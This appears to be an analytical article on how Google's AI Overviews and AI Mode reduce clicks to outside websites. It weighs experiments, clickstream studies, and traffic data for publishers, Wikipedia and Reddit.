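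The extension recorded each person's searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks and could change what Google displayed. A control group of 396 people saw ordinary Google. For another 374 people, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Before the experiment, the groups were alike in age, attitudes to AI and browsing habits. The control group had averaged about 243 visits to Google pages in the previous 20 days, and the AI Mode group about 242.

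More than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change to Google or were not sure, so they were unlikely to guess what the researchers wanted and behave accordingly. People in the AI Mode group, however, almost certainly noticed the change.

### Clicks with and without AI Overviews

On searches where Google would show an AI Overview, hiding it raised outside clicks from 0.38 to 0.61 per search in the April draft. In the June revision, PPC Land reports, outside clicks rose from 0.37 to 0.62 per search and the share of zero-click searches fell from 73% to 54%. An AI Overview therefore removes about 40% of the outside clicks on the searches where it appears.

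On searches that had no AI Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have clicked equally often. The control group averaged 0.63 clicks per search and the group with AI Overviews hidden averaged 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance. This makes it unlikely that the group without AI Overviews simply contained people who click more.

When the overview was at the very top of the page, hiding it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When it was lower down, clicks barely changed, at 0.68 and 0.69. Google decides where each overview goes, so part of this difference may come from the kinds of queries that get an overview at the top. In the June revision, hiding overviews added 0.26 clicks to the average search for information, but had no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy.

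About 60% of participants kept the extension installed after the two weeks, the researchers told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, a podcast interview. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the groups switched, hiding AI Overviews from people who had seen them and restoring them for the others. The results were consistent with those of the first two weeks.

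### Clicks in AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen added the AI Mode group because they thought Google Search might eventually look like AI Mode. The table gives the April draft's figures for all searches, whether or not they would have had an AI Overview.

| April draft | Ordinary Google | AI Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |

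The June revision slightly changes the control group's figures, to 0.53 clicks per search and 59% zero-click searches, according to Karooya, an advertising software company. The AI Mode figures are unchanged. Based on the June figures, AI Mode users made 32% fewer outside clicks per search than people using ordinary Google, or 17 fewer website visits per 100 searches.

Most of this loss came from searches where people opened no websites, rather than from people opening fewer websites when they did click. Searches with at least one outside click averaged about 1.3 such clicks on ordinary Google and 1.2 in AI Mode.

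AI Mode also reduced clicks to websites more than AI Overviews did. Across all searches in the April draft, the group with ordinary Google made 0.12 fewer clicks per search than the group without AI Overviews. The AI Mode group made 0.16 fewer clicks per search than the ordinary Google group, and 44% fewer than the group without AI Overviews.

### Why the AI Mode result is exploratory

These differences are too large to be chance. The main problem is that many more people left the AI Mode group than the other two, so Agarwal and Sen call the AI Mode result exploratory. Some uninstalled the extension, even though anyone who did so before the two weeks were over lost a bonus.

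Others got around it by installing a second extension that added a short code to their searches, which made Google show a plain page of web links. They could keep the first extension and still collect the bonus. The researchers treated a person's first search of this kind as the point when they left the experiment.

Random assignment made the three groups alike at the start, but the people who stayed in AI Mode for two weeks may differ from those who gave up. If so, comparing only those who stayed with the whole control group can overstate or understate how many clicks AI Mode removes.

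Suppose 40% of people would leave AI Mode if assigned to it. On ordinary Google, they would make 0.65 clicks per search, and the 60% who would stay would make 0.45. The overall average would be 0.53, as in the control group. If those who stay make 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode, their clicks have fallen by 0.09, or 20%. But the experiment would compare 0.36 with 0.53 and show a fall of 0.17, or 32%, because its control group includes people who would have left. If the people who stayed were the ones who clicked more on ordinary Google, the experiment would understate the fall.

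One result in the April draft suggests that the fall is overstated. On searches with an AI Overview, control-group participants who were comfortable with AI tools made about 0.14 fewer outside clicks per search than the rest. People comfortable with AI also seem the most likely to tolerate AI Mode. If they were, the participants who stayed clicked less in AI Mode than the full group would have. This is only a hint, because the result concerns AI Overviews and the researchers do not report how comfortable the people who left were with AI.

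The extension also recorded only activity in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants who got tired of AI Mode could search on their phones instead, and those searches would be missing from the data. Searches for a particular website, which usually end in a click, seem especially likely to be missed this way.

The researchers had expected more people to leave the AI Mode group, which is partly why they treated its results as exploratory. Their caution is justified, and the 32% should not be considered as reliable as the 40% for AI Overviews.

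### What counts as one search

Clicks per search are hard to measure in AI Mode because it is not obvious what counts as one search. On the ordinary results page, each query is a separate search with its own page of links. In AI Mode, a person may ask a question, narrow it down, ask about something else and then type "thanks", all in one conversation.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) count the whole conversation as one search and credit it with every click made along the way. Before they had any results, they wrote in the public plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, that comparisons with AI Mode would need "more aggregation" because the search experience would be different.

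This count favors AI Mode. If a conversation contains two questions and produces 0.36 clicks, it produces 0.18 clicks per question. The table compares AI Mode with ordinary Google at different average conversation lengths, using ordinary Google's June figure of 0.53 clicks per search.

| Questions per conversation | AI Mode clicks per question | Fall compared with ordinary Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 32% |
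| 1.5 | 0.24 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 77% |

The average length of a conversation in the experiment therefore matters, but the drafts' headline results do not include it. The AI Mode group started 12,507 conversations, about 42 for each person assigned to it. The other two groups made about 91 searches per person in the April draft. The gap exists partly because follow-up questions are counted within a conversation instead of as separate searches, partly because people left, and perhaps partly because people searched less.

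Counting every question as a separate search would make AI Mode appear to send fewer clicks per search than it does. Some follow-ups, such as "thanks" or "make that shorter", aren't searches in the usual sense, and people wouldn't expect them to lead to a website.

It may be fairer to compare whole tasks, such as choosing a washing machine, but people often need several searches for a task on ordinary Google too. Someone who needs two makes about 1.06 outside clicks on average. Replacing both searches with one AI Mode conversation would leave 0.36 clicks, a fall of 66%, the same as in the table. The 32% figure is the loss per task only if one conversation replaces one ordinary search, and the loss is larger if it replaces more.

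Counting each conversation as a single search makes the loss of clicks look smaller, but attrition among people who dislike AI Mode may make it look larger. The published figures don't show which effect is stronger.

### How the two experiments compare

Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode lowered the share of searches leading to an outside website by 18.8 percentage points. The most comparable figure in Agarwal and Sen's June revision is an 11-point fall, from 41% to 30%. They also report a 32% fall in clicks per search, but that is a different measure and isn't comparable to the 18.8-point fall.

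Both experiments found that AI Mode reduces clicks, and their results were similar when the AI features were removed. Click-through rose by 8.8 points in one and 10 points in the other, although Wang and colleagues removed AI Mode as well as AI Overviews. This similarity makes it less likely that the gap between 18.8 and 11 comes from general differences in participants or click recording. Something specific to AI Mode probably explains much of it.

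The two studies' click rates for AI Mode may differ because of how they count conversations. If Wang and colleagues treated each follow-up question as a new search, their rate would be lower than Agarwal and Sen's even if people in both studies behaved the same way.

A small number of follow-up questions would be enough to explain the difference between the two experiments. Suppose people in both started from a click-through rate of 41% on ordinary Google. A fall of 18.8 points would leave 22.2%. Agarwal and Sen's 30% per conversation is equivalent to 22.2% per question if conversations average 1.35 questions, or about one follow-up for every three conversations, and no conversation has clicks after more than one question.

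Other differences could also matter. Agarwal and Sen kept people in AI Mode for two weeks, while Dobler reports that Wang and colleagues did so for one. Agarwal and Sen's participants therefore had longer to give up on it or get used to it. The two teams may also have tested different versions of AI Mode.

In Agarwal and Sen's control group, 41% of searches led to a website. If Wang and colleagues' participants started at the same rate, as they plausibly did, the 18.8-point fall took them from 41% to about 22%, a relative drop of about 46%.

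### Where the 93% figure comes from

Articles about AI Mode often repeat a much more dramatic number, that 93% of searches there end without a click. It comes from *Google AI Mode's Early Adoption and SEO Impact* (Yudina and Drozdov, 2025), a study by Semrush, which sells tools for tracking brands' visibility in search and AI answers. Yudina and Drozdov examined almost 69 million Google sessions on US desktop computers between 1 May and 5 July 2025, using clickstream data, which records the sequence of pages that a large panel of people visit.

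Between 6% and 8% of the study's AI Mode sessions led to an outside website. This figure comes from a small part of the data, since AI Mode's share of sessions rose from 0.25% to only a little over 1%. The study restates the result as 92% to 94% of AI Mode searches having no click, but those percentages describe sessions, which contained two to three searches on average. If only one search in each session that reached an outside website led to a click, about 97% of searches would have had no click.

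The figure usually appears beside two others from Semrush, zero-click rates of about 34% for Google searches without an AI Overview and 43% for those with one. Comparing the three suggests that AI Mode cuts click-through by 50 percentage points or more, but Yudina and Drozdov warn that the percentages come from separate studies with different methods and periods.

Estimates of the zero-click rate for ordinary Google vary widely between studies. Agarwal and Sen found a rate of 59%, and SparkToro's estimate for all US searches in early 2026 was as high as 68%, while Semrush's rates are far lower. Search Engine Land also warns against comparing SparkToro's own estimates across years, because they come from different data providers. Two rates can be safely compared only when they come from the same people or the same method.

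*Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) reports even lower early figures, based on data from the web analytics company Similarweb on more than 100,000 AI Mode users between 20 May and 19 August 2025. Fewer than about 3% of their AI Mode searches led to a click on a website outside Google, and the rate did not rise over the three months.

The two studies' results may be closer than they seem, because Semrush counted sessions and Similarweb counted searches. At two or three queries per session, Semrush's 6% to 8% of sessions becomes 2% to 4% of queries, which is close to Similarweb's figure. This comparison works only if Similarweb counted follow-up questions as separate searches, but Sussman notes that follow-ups in AI Mode create new URLs that were not yet trackable as queries.

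Both date from AI Mode's first months, and neither describes the product as it is now. Semrush's data begin before the US launch, when only volunteers in Search Labs had access. Sussman warned that many people were trying AI Mode out of curiosity while Google promoted it with pop-ups. Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow got a surprisingly large share of the clicks, which suggests that early users were not typical.

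### Why browsing records show so few clicks

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 30% of AI Mode conversations led to an outside website, roughly four times Semrush's rate for sessions. Much of the gap probably comes from what people searched for. All of the participants' searches went to AI Mode, including those for their bank or a shop, whereas people who choose AI Mode can still use the ordinary results page to reach a particular website.

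By a rough calculation, AI Mode could send about half as many people to websites if they used it only to look for information. In the June revision, 71% of searches were for information, 18% were for a particular website and 12% were about buying or doing something. Suppose that in AI Mode three-quarters of the searches for a website and half of the searches about buying or doing something led to a click. Those two groups would supply 19.5 of the 30 searches in every 100 that led to a click. The other 10.5 would come from the 71 searches for information, a click-through rate of about 15%, compared with 30% overall.

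Smaller studies of AI Mode also show that clicks depend on the task. In *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals* (2025), Indig and Johnson gave 37 people seven search tasks and recorded 250 sessions. According to Indig's newsletter, Growth Memo, participants visited no outside site in 77.6% of the sessions. The clicks that did occur were mostly for shopping.

*Users behave differently in AI Overviews vs. AI Mode* (Indig, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 study of 185 tasks involving expensive or important purchases, people clicked nothing in 64% of the AI Mode tasks. The article is mainly about a separate set of 846,000 search sessions used to study AI Overviews, so the 64% figure is easy to misattribute.

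The highest rate comes from user tests of people choosing doctors, dentists and other services. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries* reports that AI Mode led to website visits on 69% of these queries, and argues that earlier studies had concentrated on searches for information. A person can read about a skin condition in an AI answer but has to contact a clinic to get it examined.

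| Evidence on AI Mode | What people were doing | What counts as one case | Share leading to an outside website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussman | Their own searches, by choice | Search | Under about 3% |
| Yudina and Drozdov | Their own searches, by choice | Session | 6% to 8% |
| Growth Memo | Seven set tasks | Session | 22.4% |
| Agarwal and Sen | All their own searches, by assignment | Conversation | 30% |
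| Indig | Important purchases | Task | At most 36% |
| Search Engine Land | Choosing a doctor or other service | Query | 69% |

Someone in a usability test who knows that a researcher is watching may check an answer more carefully than at home, or stop as soon as the task seems finished. So the rates in the lower half of the table are useful for comparing kinds of tasks, but they don't give an average for everyday use.

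Part of the gap can also come from how the data were recorded. Clickstream data list the pages a person opened, so an analyst has to infer which visits came from Google, whereas Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded the clicks directly. A panel may also count a results page again when someone reloads or returns to it, which increases the count of results pages without adding clicks.

Low click rates are common in such data even for ordinary Google. Pew's panel clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper based on that panel's browsing, found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits where an overview appeared. In Agarwal and Sen's data, such links supplied about 8% of all clicks, according to ProMarket. The 1% is a share of visits and the 8%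 is a share of clicks, so the two figures don't conflict.

More importantly, the 93% figure does not show how many clicks AI Mode removed, because some of those sessions would have ended without a click on the ordinary results page too. In Agarwal and Sen's June revision, only 27% of searches with an AI Overview led to an outside website. If people take similar questions to AI Mode, ordinary Google would have sent them to a website about 27% of the time, so AI Mode could have lowered their click-through rate by at most about 27 percentage points.

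## Whether more searches make up for fewer clicks

Google's claim that total traffic has stayed level could be true even if each search leads to fewer clicks on websites, as long as the number of searches has risen enough to compensate. Outsiders can estimate clicks per search from panels of users, but only Google can check the total, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* (2026) points out.

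### How many extra searches websites would need

In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search on ordinary Google and 0.36 in AI Mode, which is 31% fewer. If everyone switched to AI Mode at those rates, people would have to search about 44% more for websites to get the same number of clicks. The increase has to be larger than 31% because each extra search also produces only 0.36 clicks.

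Agarwal and Sen count a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so follow-up questions do not count toward the 44%. Suppose 100 people each replace one ordinary search with an AI Mode conversation containing two questions. Google could record 200 queries instead of 100, while clicks to websites fell from 52 to 36. Growth in queries is therefore weak evidence about visits unless Google explains how it counts follow-up questions, which it has not done, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* (2026).

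SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) allows a similar calculation for all US searches. It uses browsing records that the data company Similarweb collected from January to April 2026. Every 1,000 searches produced 232 unpaid clicks to outside websites, compared with 360 in SparkToro's 2024 report. The number of US searches would have had to grow by 55% between the two reports to make up the difference.

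That figure is rough because the 2024 data came from a different company's panel. It also doesn't directly contradict Google, whose claim of stable traffic covered clicks worldwide in the year to August 2025.

### Whether people search more

Google's latest evidence came on 28 October 2026, when its parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly results. Pichai, who runs both companies, said searches were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years and credited Google's investments in AI. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* that Pichai did not give the growth rate. Alphabet also did not separate AI Mode from the rest of Search or connect the extra searches with visits to websites.

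Agarwal and Sen's experiment tested one part of Google's argument, that AI Overviews encourage people to search more. Hiding the overviews made no difference to the number of searches, so extra searches did not make up for the clicks that the overviews removed. But the main comparison lasted only two weeks, and people might take months to get used to asking Google more questions. All the participants already used Google regularly, so the experiment could not show whether AI Overviews attract new users.

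The result does not apply directly to AI Mode. In the closest evidence on AI Mode, Wang and colleagues found that people restricted to it had fewer search sessions, whereas Google's argument requires more. People who choose AI Mode for some questions and use ordinary Google for the rest could still search more overall.

In SparkToro's data, the share of searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, to about 29%, which is one sign that people are searching more. Some people may have searched again because they became curious about something else, and others may have retyped a query that had not worked. Both kinds of search add to Google's total, but retyped queries do not show that people found new reasons to use Google.

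Chatbots, however, reduce the number of searches on traditional engines. Researchers at Bocconi University compared US households that gained access to ChatGPT Search with similar households that did not use ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal reports that access reduced traditional searches by 9.4%, or about three a week, and by 17% after 20 weeks. A comparison limited to people who already used ChatGPT found a smaller fall of 4.9%. Google's total searches can still grow if it gains users or if other people search more, but websites lose some visits to chatbots regardless of how Google changes its search page.

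Alphabet doesn't publish a count of organic clicks, but it does report on advertising. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Google showed 14% fewer advertisements on partner sites in the third quarter of 2026. The fall could come from fewer people visiting those sites or from publishers switching to other advertising companies, so the figure is a poor substitute for a count of visits.

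### How much of Search goes through AI Mode

Only 0.34% of US searches went to AI Mode between January and April 2026, according to SparkToro. Over the same period, 68% of searches ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024. SparkToro's click count includes visits to YouTube, Google Maps and advertisers. Unpaid links to outside websites received 232 clicks per 1,000 searches, so at least 77% of searches led to no such click.

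AI Mode cannot have caused much of the rise in zero-click searches. Even if every AI Mode search ended without a click and would have produced one on ordinary Google, AI Mode would account for only 0.34 points of the 7.6-percentage-point rise. Fishkin, the SparkToro co-founder who wrote the analysis, attributes most of the rise to AI Overviews, though the change of panel may explain part of it.

Other estimates of AI Mode's share are also low. Before Wang and colleagues assigned anyone to AI Mode, in March 2026, their participants used it for 0.6% of searches. Yudina and Drozdov's figure of slightly more than 1% in early July 2025 is a share of sessions, so the share of searches may have been smaller.

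These shares can be consistent with Google's report of more than a billion monthly users, because a monthly user is anyone who opens AI Mode at least once in a month. If a billion people averaged 1.4 AI Mode searches in a month when Google handled 400 billion searches, AI Mode's share would be 0.35%. Google's count also covers the whole world and the Google phone app, while SparkToro's covers only searches in US web browsers.

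Similarweb's count of AI Mode visits has the same limitation. *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that visits rose from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026. A billion people would make more than 279 million visits in a month, so Similarweb must be missing much of AI Mode's use or covering only some countries. Its figures still show that visits grew about 2.2 times in 11 months. Google reported much faster growth, with queries more than doubling every quarter.

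Starting from 0.34% of searches around the beginning of March, AI Mode would have reached about 0.65% by December 2026 at Similarweb's growth rate, or about 2.7% if queries doubled every quarter. Both estimates assume that the total number of searches stayed the same and that worldwide growth rates also apply to the US.

Google's revenue suggests that AI Mode's share of searches has grown since spring. Search revenue grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 12% in the third. In *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*, Southern (2026) reports that one reason given for the slowdown was that AI Mode brings in less money. If AI Mode still accounted for only 0.34% of searches, it would barely affect revenue even if it earned nothing, unless people used it mainly for searches that advertisers pay a lot for.

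AI Mode's share is also becoming harder to measure separately. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Google's chief executive described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". Someone who starts with an AI Overview and then asks a follow-up question uses both in one sitting.

### What AI Mode's growth would do to total clicks

The effect on total clicks depends on AI Mode's share of searches. Each search that moves to AI Mode produces 0.16 fewer clicks on average, so if 10% of searches move, the overall average falls from 0.52 to 0.504 clicks per search. The table applies the same calculation to other shares.

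| AI Mode's share of searches | Outside clicks per search, on average | Fall in total clicks | Extra searches needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | 0.519 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.504 | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.440 | 15% | 18% |
| 100% | 0.360 | 31% | 44% |

The total clicks column assumes that the number of searches stays the same and that each AI Mode conversation replaces one ordinary search. If each conversation replaced two, moving half of all ordinary searches to AI Mode would reduce total clicks by about 33% instead of 15%.

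The table also assumes that people who choose AI Mode bring a typical mix of searches and click as often as the people Agarwal and Sen sent there. But people seem to use AI Mode mainly for questions, and ordinary Google already sends few visitors to websites for those. In the June revision, searches with an AI Overview produced only 0.37 outside clicks each. If 10% of all searches moved to AI Mode, all of them searches that would have shown an AI Overview, and none led to an outside click, total outside clicks would fall by about 7%.

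The method in the table gives a loss of 0.2% to 0.8% of clicks at AI Mode's estimated share in December 2026. Individual sites could lose much more. A site that explains medical terms gets most of its visitors from people asking questions, while most of a bank's visitors type its name.

AI Overviews currently affect total traffic far more than AI Mode does. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, AI Overviews removed 0.12 clicks from the average search. AI Mode would have to handle about three-quarters of all searches to remove as many clicks.

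It is hard to predict when AI Mode's share might reach even 10%. If it kept doubling every quarter, it would reach 10% around May 2027. At the growth rate in Similarweb's data, it would reach 10% in early 2030.

### The August 2026 change to the results page

On 28 August 2026, Google confirmed that some AI Overviews now expand automatically when the page loads into a long answer like those in AI Mode. Overviews previously loaded as a short extract with a "Show more" button, and the first ordinary results were often visible without scrolling. The expanded answer comes with a box for follow-up questions. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), an article on a search marketing company's blog, says the longer answer pushes the first ordinary result off many people's screens.

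A Google spokesperson said overviews expand on topics where its systems determine this to be most useful. Stein, a product lead on Search, said the expansion stops if the user has started scrolling. Google did not say how many searches the change affects. Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge, at first saw expanded overviews on most of his test searches, then found that many had gone back to the short version.

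People can now see an AI Mode-style answer without choosing AI Mode, so the change could affect more people than AI Mode itself does. Searches that show such an answer would not count towards AI Mode's share. Similarweb found AI Overviews on about 43% of searches in mid-2026, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives Semrush's estimate as 48%. Xu and colleagues found them on only 13.7% of trending queries, many of which were not questions.

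The same blog article argues that the roughly 40% loss of clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured is now a minimum for searches whose overviews expand. This prediction is plausible, since their experiment tested the shorter version and found that overviews at the top of the page removed the most clicks. But a longer answer can contain more links, and people can scroll past it to the ordinary results, which they can't do in AI Mode. To show how many clicks the expansion removes, an experiment would have to compare the two designs directly.

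### Search traffic to publishers

The most widely quoted figures on publishers' traffic come from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to their websites. Google Search sent a third less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* (2026). Traffic from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone apps, fell by 21%. Discover shows articles without a search, so this decline is separate from the fall in search traffic.

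The one-third fall in publishers' Google search traffic since November 2024 overstates the longer decline. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that search traffic was down 21% since May 2023. If both declines are measured to the same month, traffic must have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, and nearly half of the later fall reversed that rise. November 2024 was also the month of a US presidential election, when people read more news than usual.

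Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic, according to Chartbeat figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Over the two years to early 2026, search traffic fell by 60% at publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% at medium-sized publishers and by 22% at large ones. Reid has argued that AI search could help small publishers find readers, but any gain was too small to offset their other losses.

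AI Mode can have caused only a small part of these falls. Many of the visits were lost before most countries had AI Mode, and estimates of its US share have been around 1% or lower. Even if nobody who used it clicked a link, that share is too small to explain the loss of a third of search traffic to thousands of sites.

AI Overviews probably explain more of the loss, but Chartbeat's figures can't separate their effect from that of chatbots, changes in Google's rankings or a quieter news year. Chatbots may particularly affect traffic to small sites. Padilla and colleagues followed people who started using chatbots in 2023, before AI Overviews existed. UCLA Anderson Review reports that these people eventually made 21.7% fewer searches. Their browsing of the 500 largest websites didn't fall significantly, but their activity on sites in the bottom quarter of web traffic, which are generally small,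 fell by 41.8%.

The decline has also varied by region. PPC Land's *Southeast Asia publishers lose 5% of search traffic as Africa gains* (2026) reports that search's share of traffic to African publishers in Chartbeat's network rose from 41% to 48%. This suggests that a worldwide average can hide large differences between publishers, although African sites may not have received more visits, because the share would also rise if traffic from other sources fell.

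### Wikipedia's loss from AI Overviews

Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. These counts include visits from any extra searches people make, so they can show whether more searching compensated for fewer clicks. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used them in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* to measure the effect of AI Overviews.

The researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German or French, from December 2023 to December 2024. Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May 2024 but did not make them a standard feature in Germany or France that year. The comparison would cancel out changes in interest shared by all three languages, so a fall only in English would suggest an effect of the overviews.

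Search traffic to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% compared with the German ones and by 4.82% compared with the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Extra searches therefore did not make up for the lost visits.

The fall is much smaller than the 40% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment because it averages over all searches, including those without an AI Overview. Also, only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits from search would have fallen by roughly 12% to 14%. The actual fall for Americans is probably smaller, since readers in Britain and India also got AI Overviews in August 2024.

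An earlier version of the study estimated Wikipedia's loss at about 15%. The October 2026 revision replaced that figure, but some later papers still cite it. Neither version measures AI Mode, which launched after the data ended.

### Reddit before and after AI Mode

Reddit had the opposite experience with AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tracked comments in 105,012 Reddit communities. Google's rules allow adult communities in the ordinary results but bar them from AI answers, so these communities could serve as a comparison group for the rest of Reddit.

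After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so most of the increase came from additional people, not regular users writing more. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most relative to their size, which supports Reid's argument that AI answers can lead people to less familiar sources.

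Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort the communities into fact-based and experience-based ones. A reader can get most of the value of a fact-based community from the posts alone, while the value of an experience-based community, such as one for relationship advice, comes from the discussion. An AI Overview can summarize a fact completely, but a summary of other people's experiences may make someone want to read the full discussion.

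Under AI Overviews alone, experience-based communities gained 9.54 more comments a day than fact-based ones. After Google expanded AI Mode to 180 countries and territories on 21 August 2025, the difference fell to −0.17. The table combines the study's estimates to show the total gain for each type of community, relative to adult communities.

| Type of community | Extra comments a day before AI Mode's expansion | Extra comments a day afterwards |
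|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Experience-based | 17.2 | 4.6 |

Experience-based communities therefore lost nearly three-quarters of their gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to people asking AI Mode for the details and advice that they used to look for on Reddit. The gain was steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after AI Mode's expansion. This timing counts against another explanation they considered, that people had simply come to trust AI answers more, because growing trust should have reduced the gain gradually.

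This timing fits AI Mode, but the size of the loss is harder to explain. Experience-based communities lost about 12.6 comments a day, roughly a tenth of the comments in an average non-adult community. AI Mode seems to have handled around 1% of US searches or fewer, and many people reach Reddit without searching at all. For AI Mode to cause the whole loss, people would have had to use it heavily for the kinds of questions that led them to Reddit. If Google's AI Overviews started citing Reddit less often that autumn, the same communities would also have lost comments.

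The study counts comments, so it can't show how many visits Reddit gained or lost. Most people who read a discussion never write in it, and their visits could rise or fall without changing the number of comments.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that AI Mode itself reduces visits to these sites. According to Search Engine Journal, the share of participants who clicked to Reddit was 21.2 percentage points lower in the AI Mode group than in the group using ordinary Google. The share was 12.5 points lower for news sites and 9.9 points lower for Wikipedia. Participants in the AI Mode group used it for 94.7% of their searches, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how many visits the sites have lost so far.

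## Whether the remaining visits are worth more

Publishers could lose many visits from Google without losing much income if the lost visits were worth little. Google's executives make this argument about AI Overviews, and some search marketers make a similar one about AI Mode.

A higher average value per visit would not prove them right. Suppose a site gets 100 visits from Google, of which 60 earn 10 cents each and 40 earn nothing. If it loses the 40 that earn nothing, the average rises from 6 cents to 10 cents, but the site still earns $6. If it loses 40 typical visits instead, the average stays at 6 cents and income falls to $3.60. How much income the site loses depends on what the missing visits would have earned.

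The remaining visits could also make up for lost ones if each became much more valuable. At the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's June revision, each would have to be worth about two-thirds more on searches with an AI Overview and 47% more in AI Mode.

### How to measure the value of a visit

Google's measure is whether the person quickly clicks back to the search results. This doesn't distinguish a wrong page from one that supplied a fact within seconds, and it misses disappointed visitors who close the page instead of going back.

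A long time on site can mean that a visitor read carefully, left a tab open over lunch, or spent ten minutes looking for a price. Agarwal and Sen warn that errors in this measure are common across the industry, according to PPC Land.

The number of pages viewed matters most to sites with advertisements, since each page can show more ads. But a visitor may open five pages because they landed on the wrong one, when the right page alone might have been enough.

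For a shop, purchases are the closest measure to income. Marketers usually report a conversion rate, the share of visits in which the person buys something, signs up or takes another action the site's owner wants. This rate misses people who come back later to buy or phone instead, and it is of little use to a newspaper that earns its money from advertising.

A visit can look better by one measure and worse by another. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Visitors Show Stronger Intent Signals Than Traditional Channels* reports that visitors from AI platforms stayed longer than visitors from organic search and were less likely to go quickly back to the previous page, but they viewed fewer pages. A site paid per page view could therefore earn less from these visits.

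Studies of purchases also disagree. *Study*, a 2025 analysis by the marketing agency Seer Interactive of its clients' websites, found that visitors from the AI search service Perplexity converted at a rate of 15.9%, against 9.77% for organic search. At those rates, 61 visits from Perplexity produce as many conversions as 100 from organic search, so the higher rate would make up for losing at most 39% of visits. However, *LLM traffic converts about the same as organic search* (2025) reports that another agency, Amsive, found no consistent advantage for chatbot visitors in six months of data from 54 websites. These figures are about chatbots and other AI services, not AI Mode.

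### Visits with and without AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen added a direct test of Google's argument to their June revision. On searches where Google would show an AI Overview, they compared visits from the groups with and without it. They checked whether the visitor returned to the results with the back button, whether the visit ended within ten seconds without further interaction, and how long the visitor spent on the page.

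The two groups did not differ detectably on any of the three measures. Southern reports that in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

The result is strong evidence against Google's argument because about 40% of the visits in the group without overviews were extra. If all the extra visits had ended within ten seconds and the others had been unaffected, about 51% of the group's visits would have been that short. If half of the extra visits had been that short, the share would have been 31%. The actual share was close to 18%, so the extra visits were about as engaged as the rest.

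The experiment could have missed a small difference. If the true share of short visits was 21% without overviews and 18% with them, about a quarter of the visits lost to overviews would have been short. That is slightly more than if overviews removed visits at random, but the other three-quarters would still have lasted longer than ten seconds.

Agarwal and Sen's measures also differ a little from Google's. They count every return to the results page, while Google counts only quick ones. Their ten-second measure includes people who went somewhere other than Google. A test with Google's cutoff might give a somewhat different result, but the result would have to differ greatly to show that overviews remove mainly bounce clicks.

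A more important limit is that the comparison mostly covers ordinary links. Links inside the overviews produced few of the clicks, so visits through them could be much better or worse than average without changing the overall figures much. In AI Mode, links in the answer are the main way to reach a website, so the finding about AI Overviews can't be applied there.

### Visits from AI Mode

The most detailed figures on visits from AI Mode come from Sussman's analysis for iPullRank, a search marketing agency. In Similarweb's data from May to August 2025, visitors from AI Mode viewed three to four pages on average, compared with about six for visitors from ordinary Google Search. They stayed for two and a half to four minutes, compared with about five.

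At the midpoints of those ranges, AI Mode visitors spent about 56 seconds on each page and other visitors spent about 50. The AI Mode visitors seem to have read at a normal pace and left sooner.

Shorter visits would add to the loss for a site that earns money from page views. If AI Mode sent a site 32% fewer visits, as in Agarwal and Sen's exploratory result, and each visitor viewed 3.5 pages instead of six, the site's page views would fall by about 60%. The two figures come from different people at different times, so the 60% only illustrates how the losses multiply.

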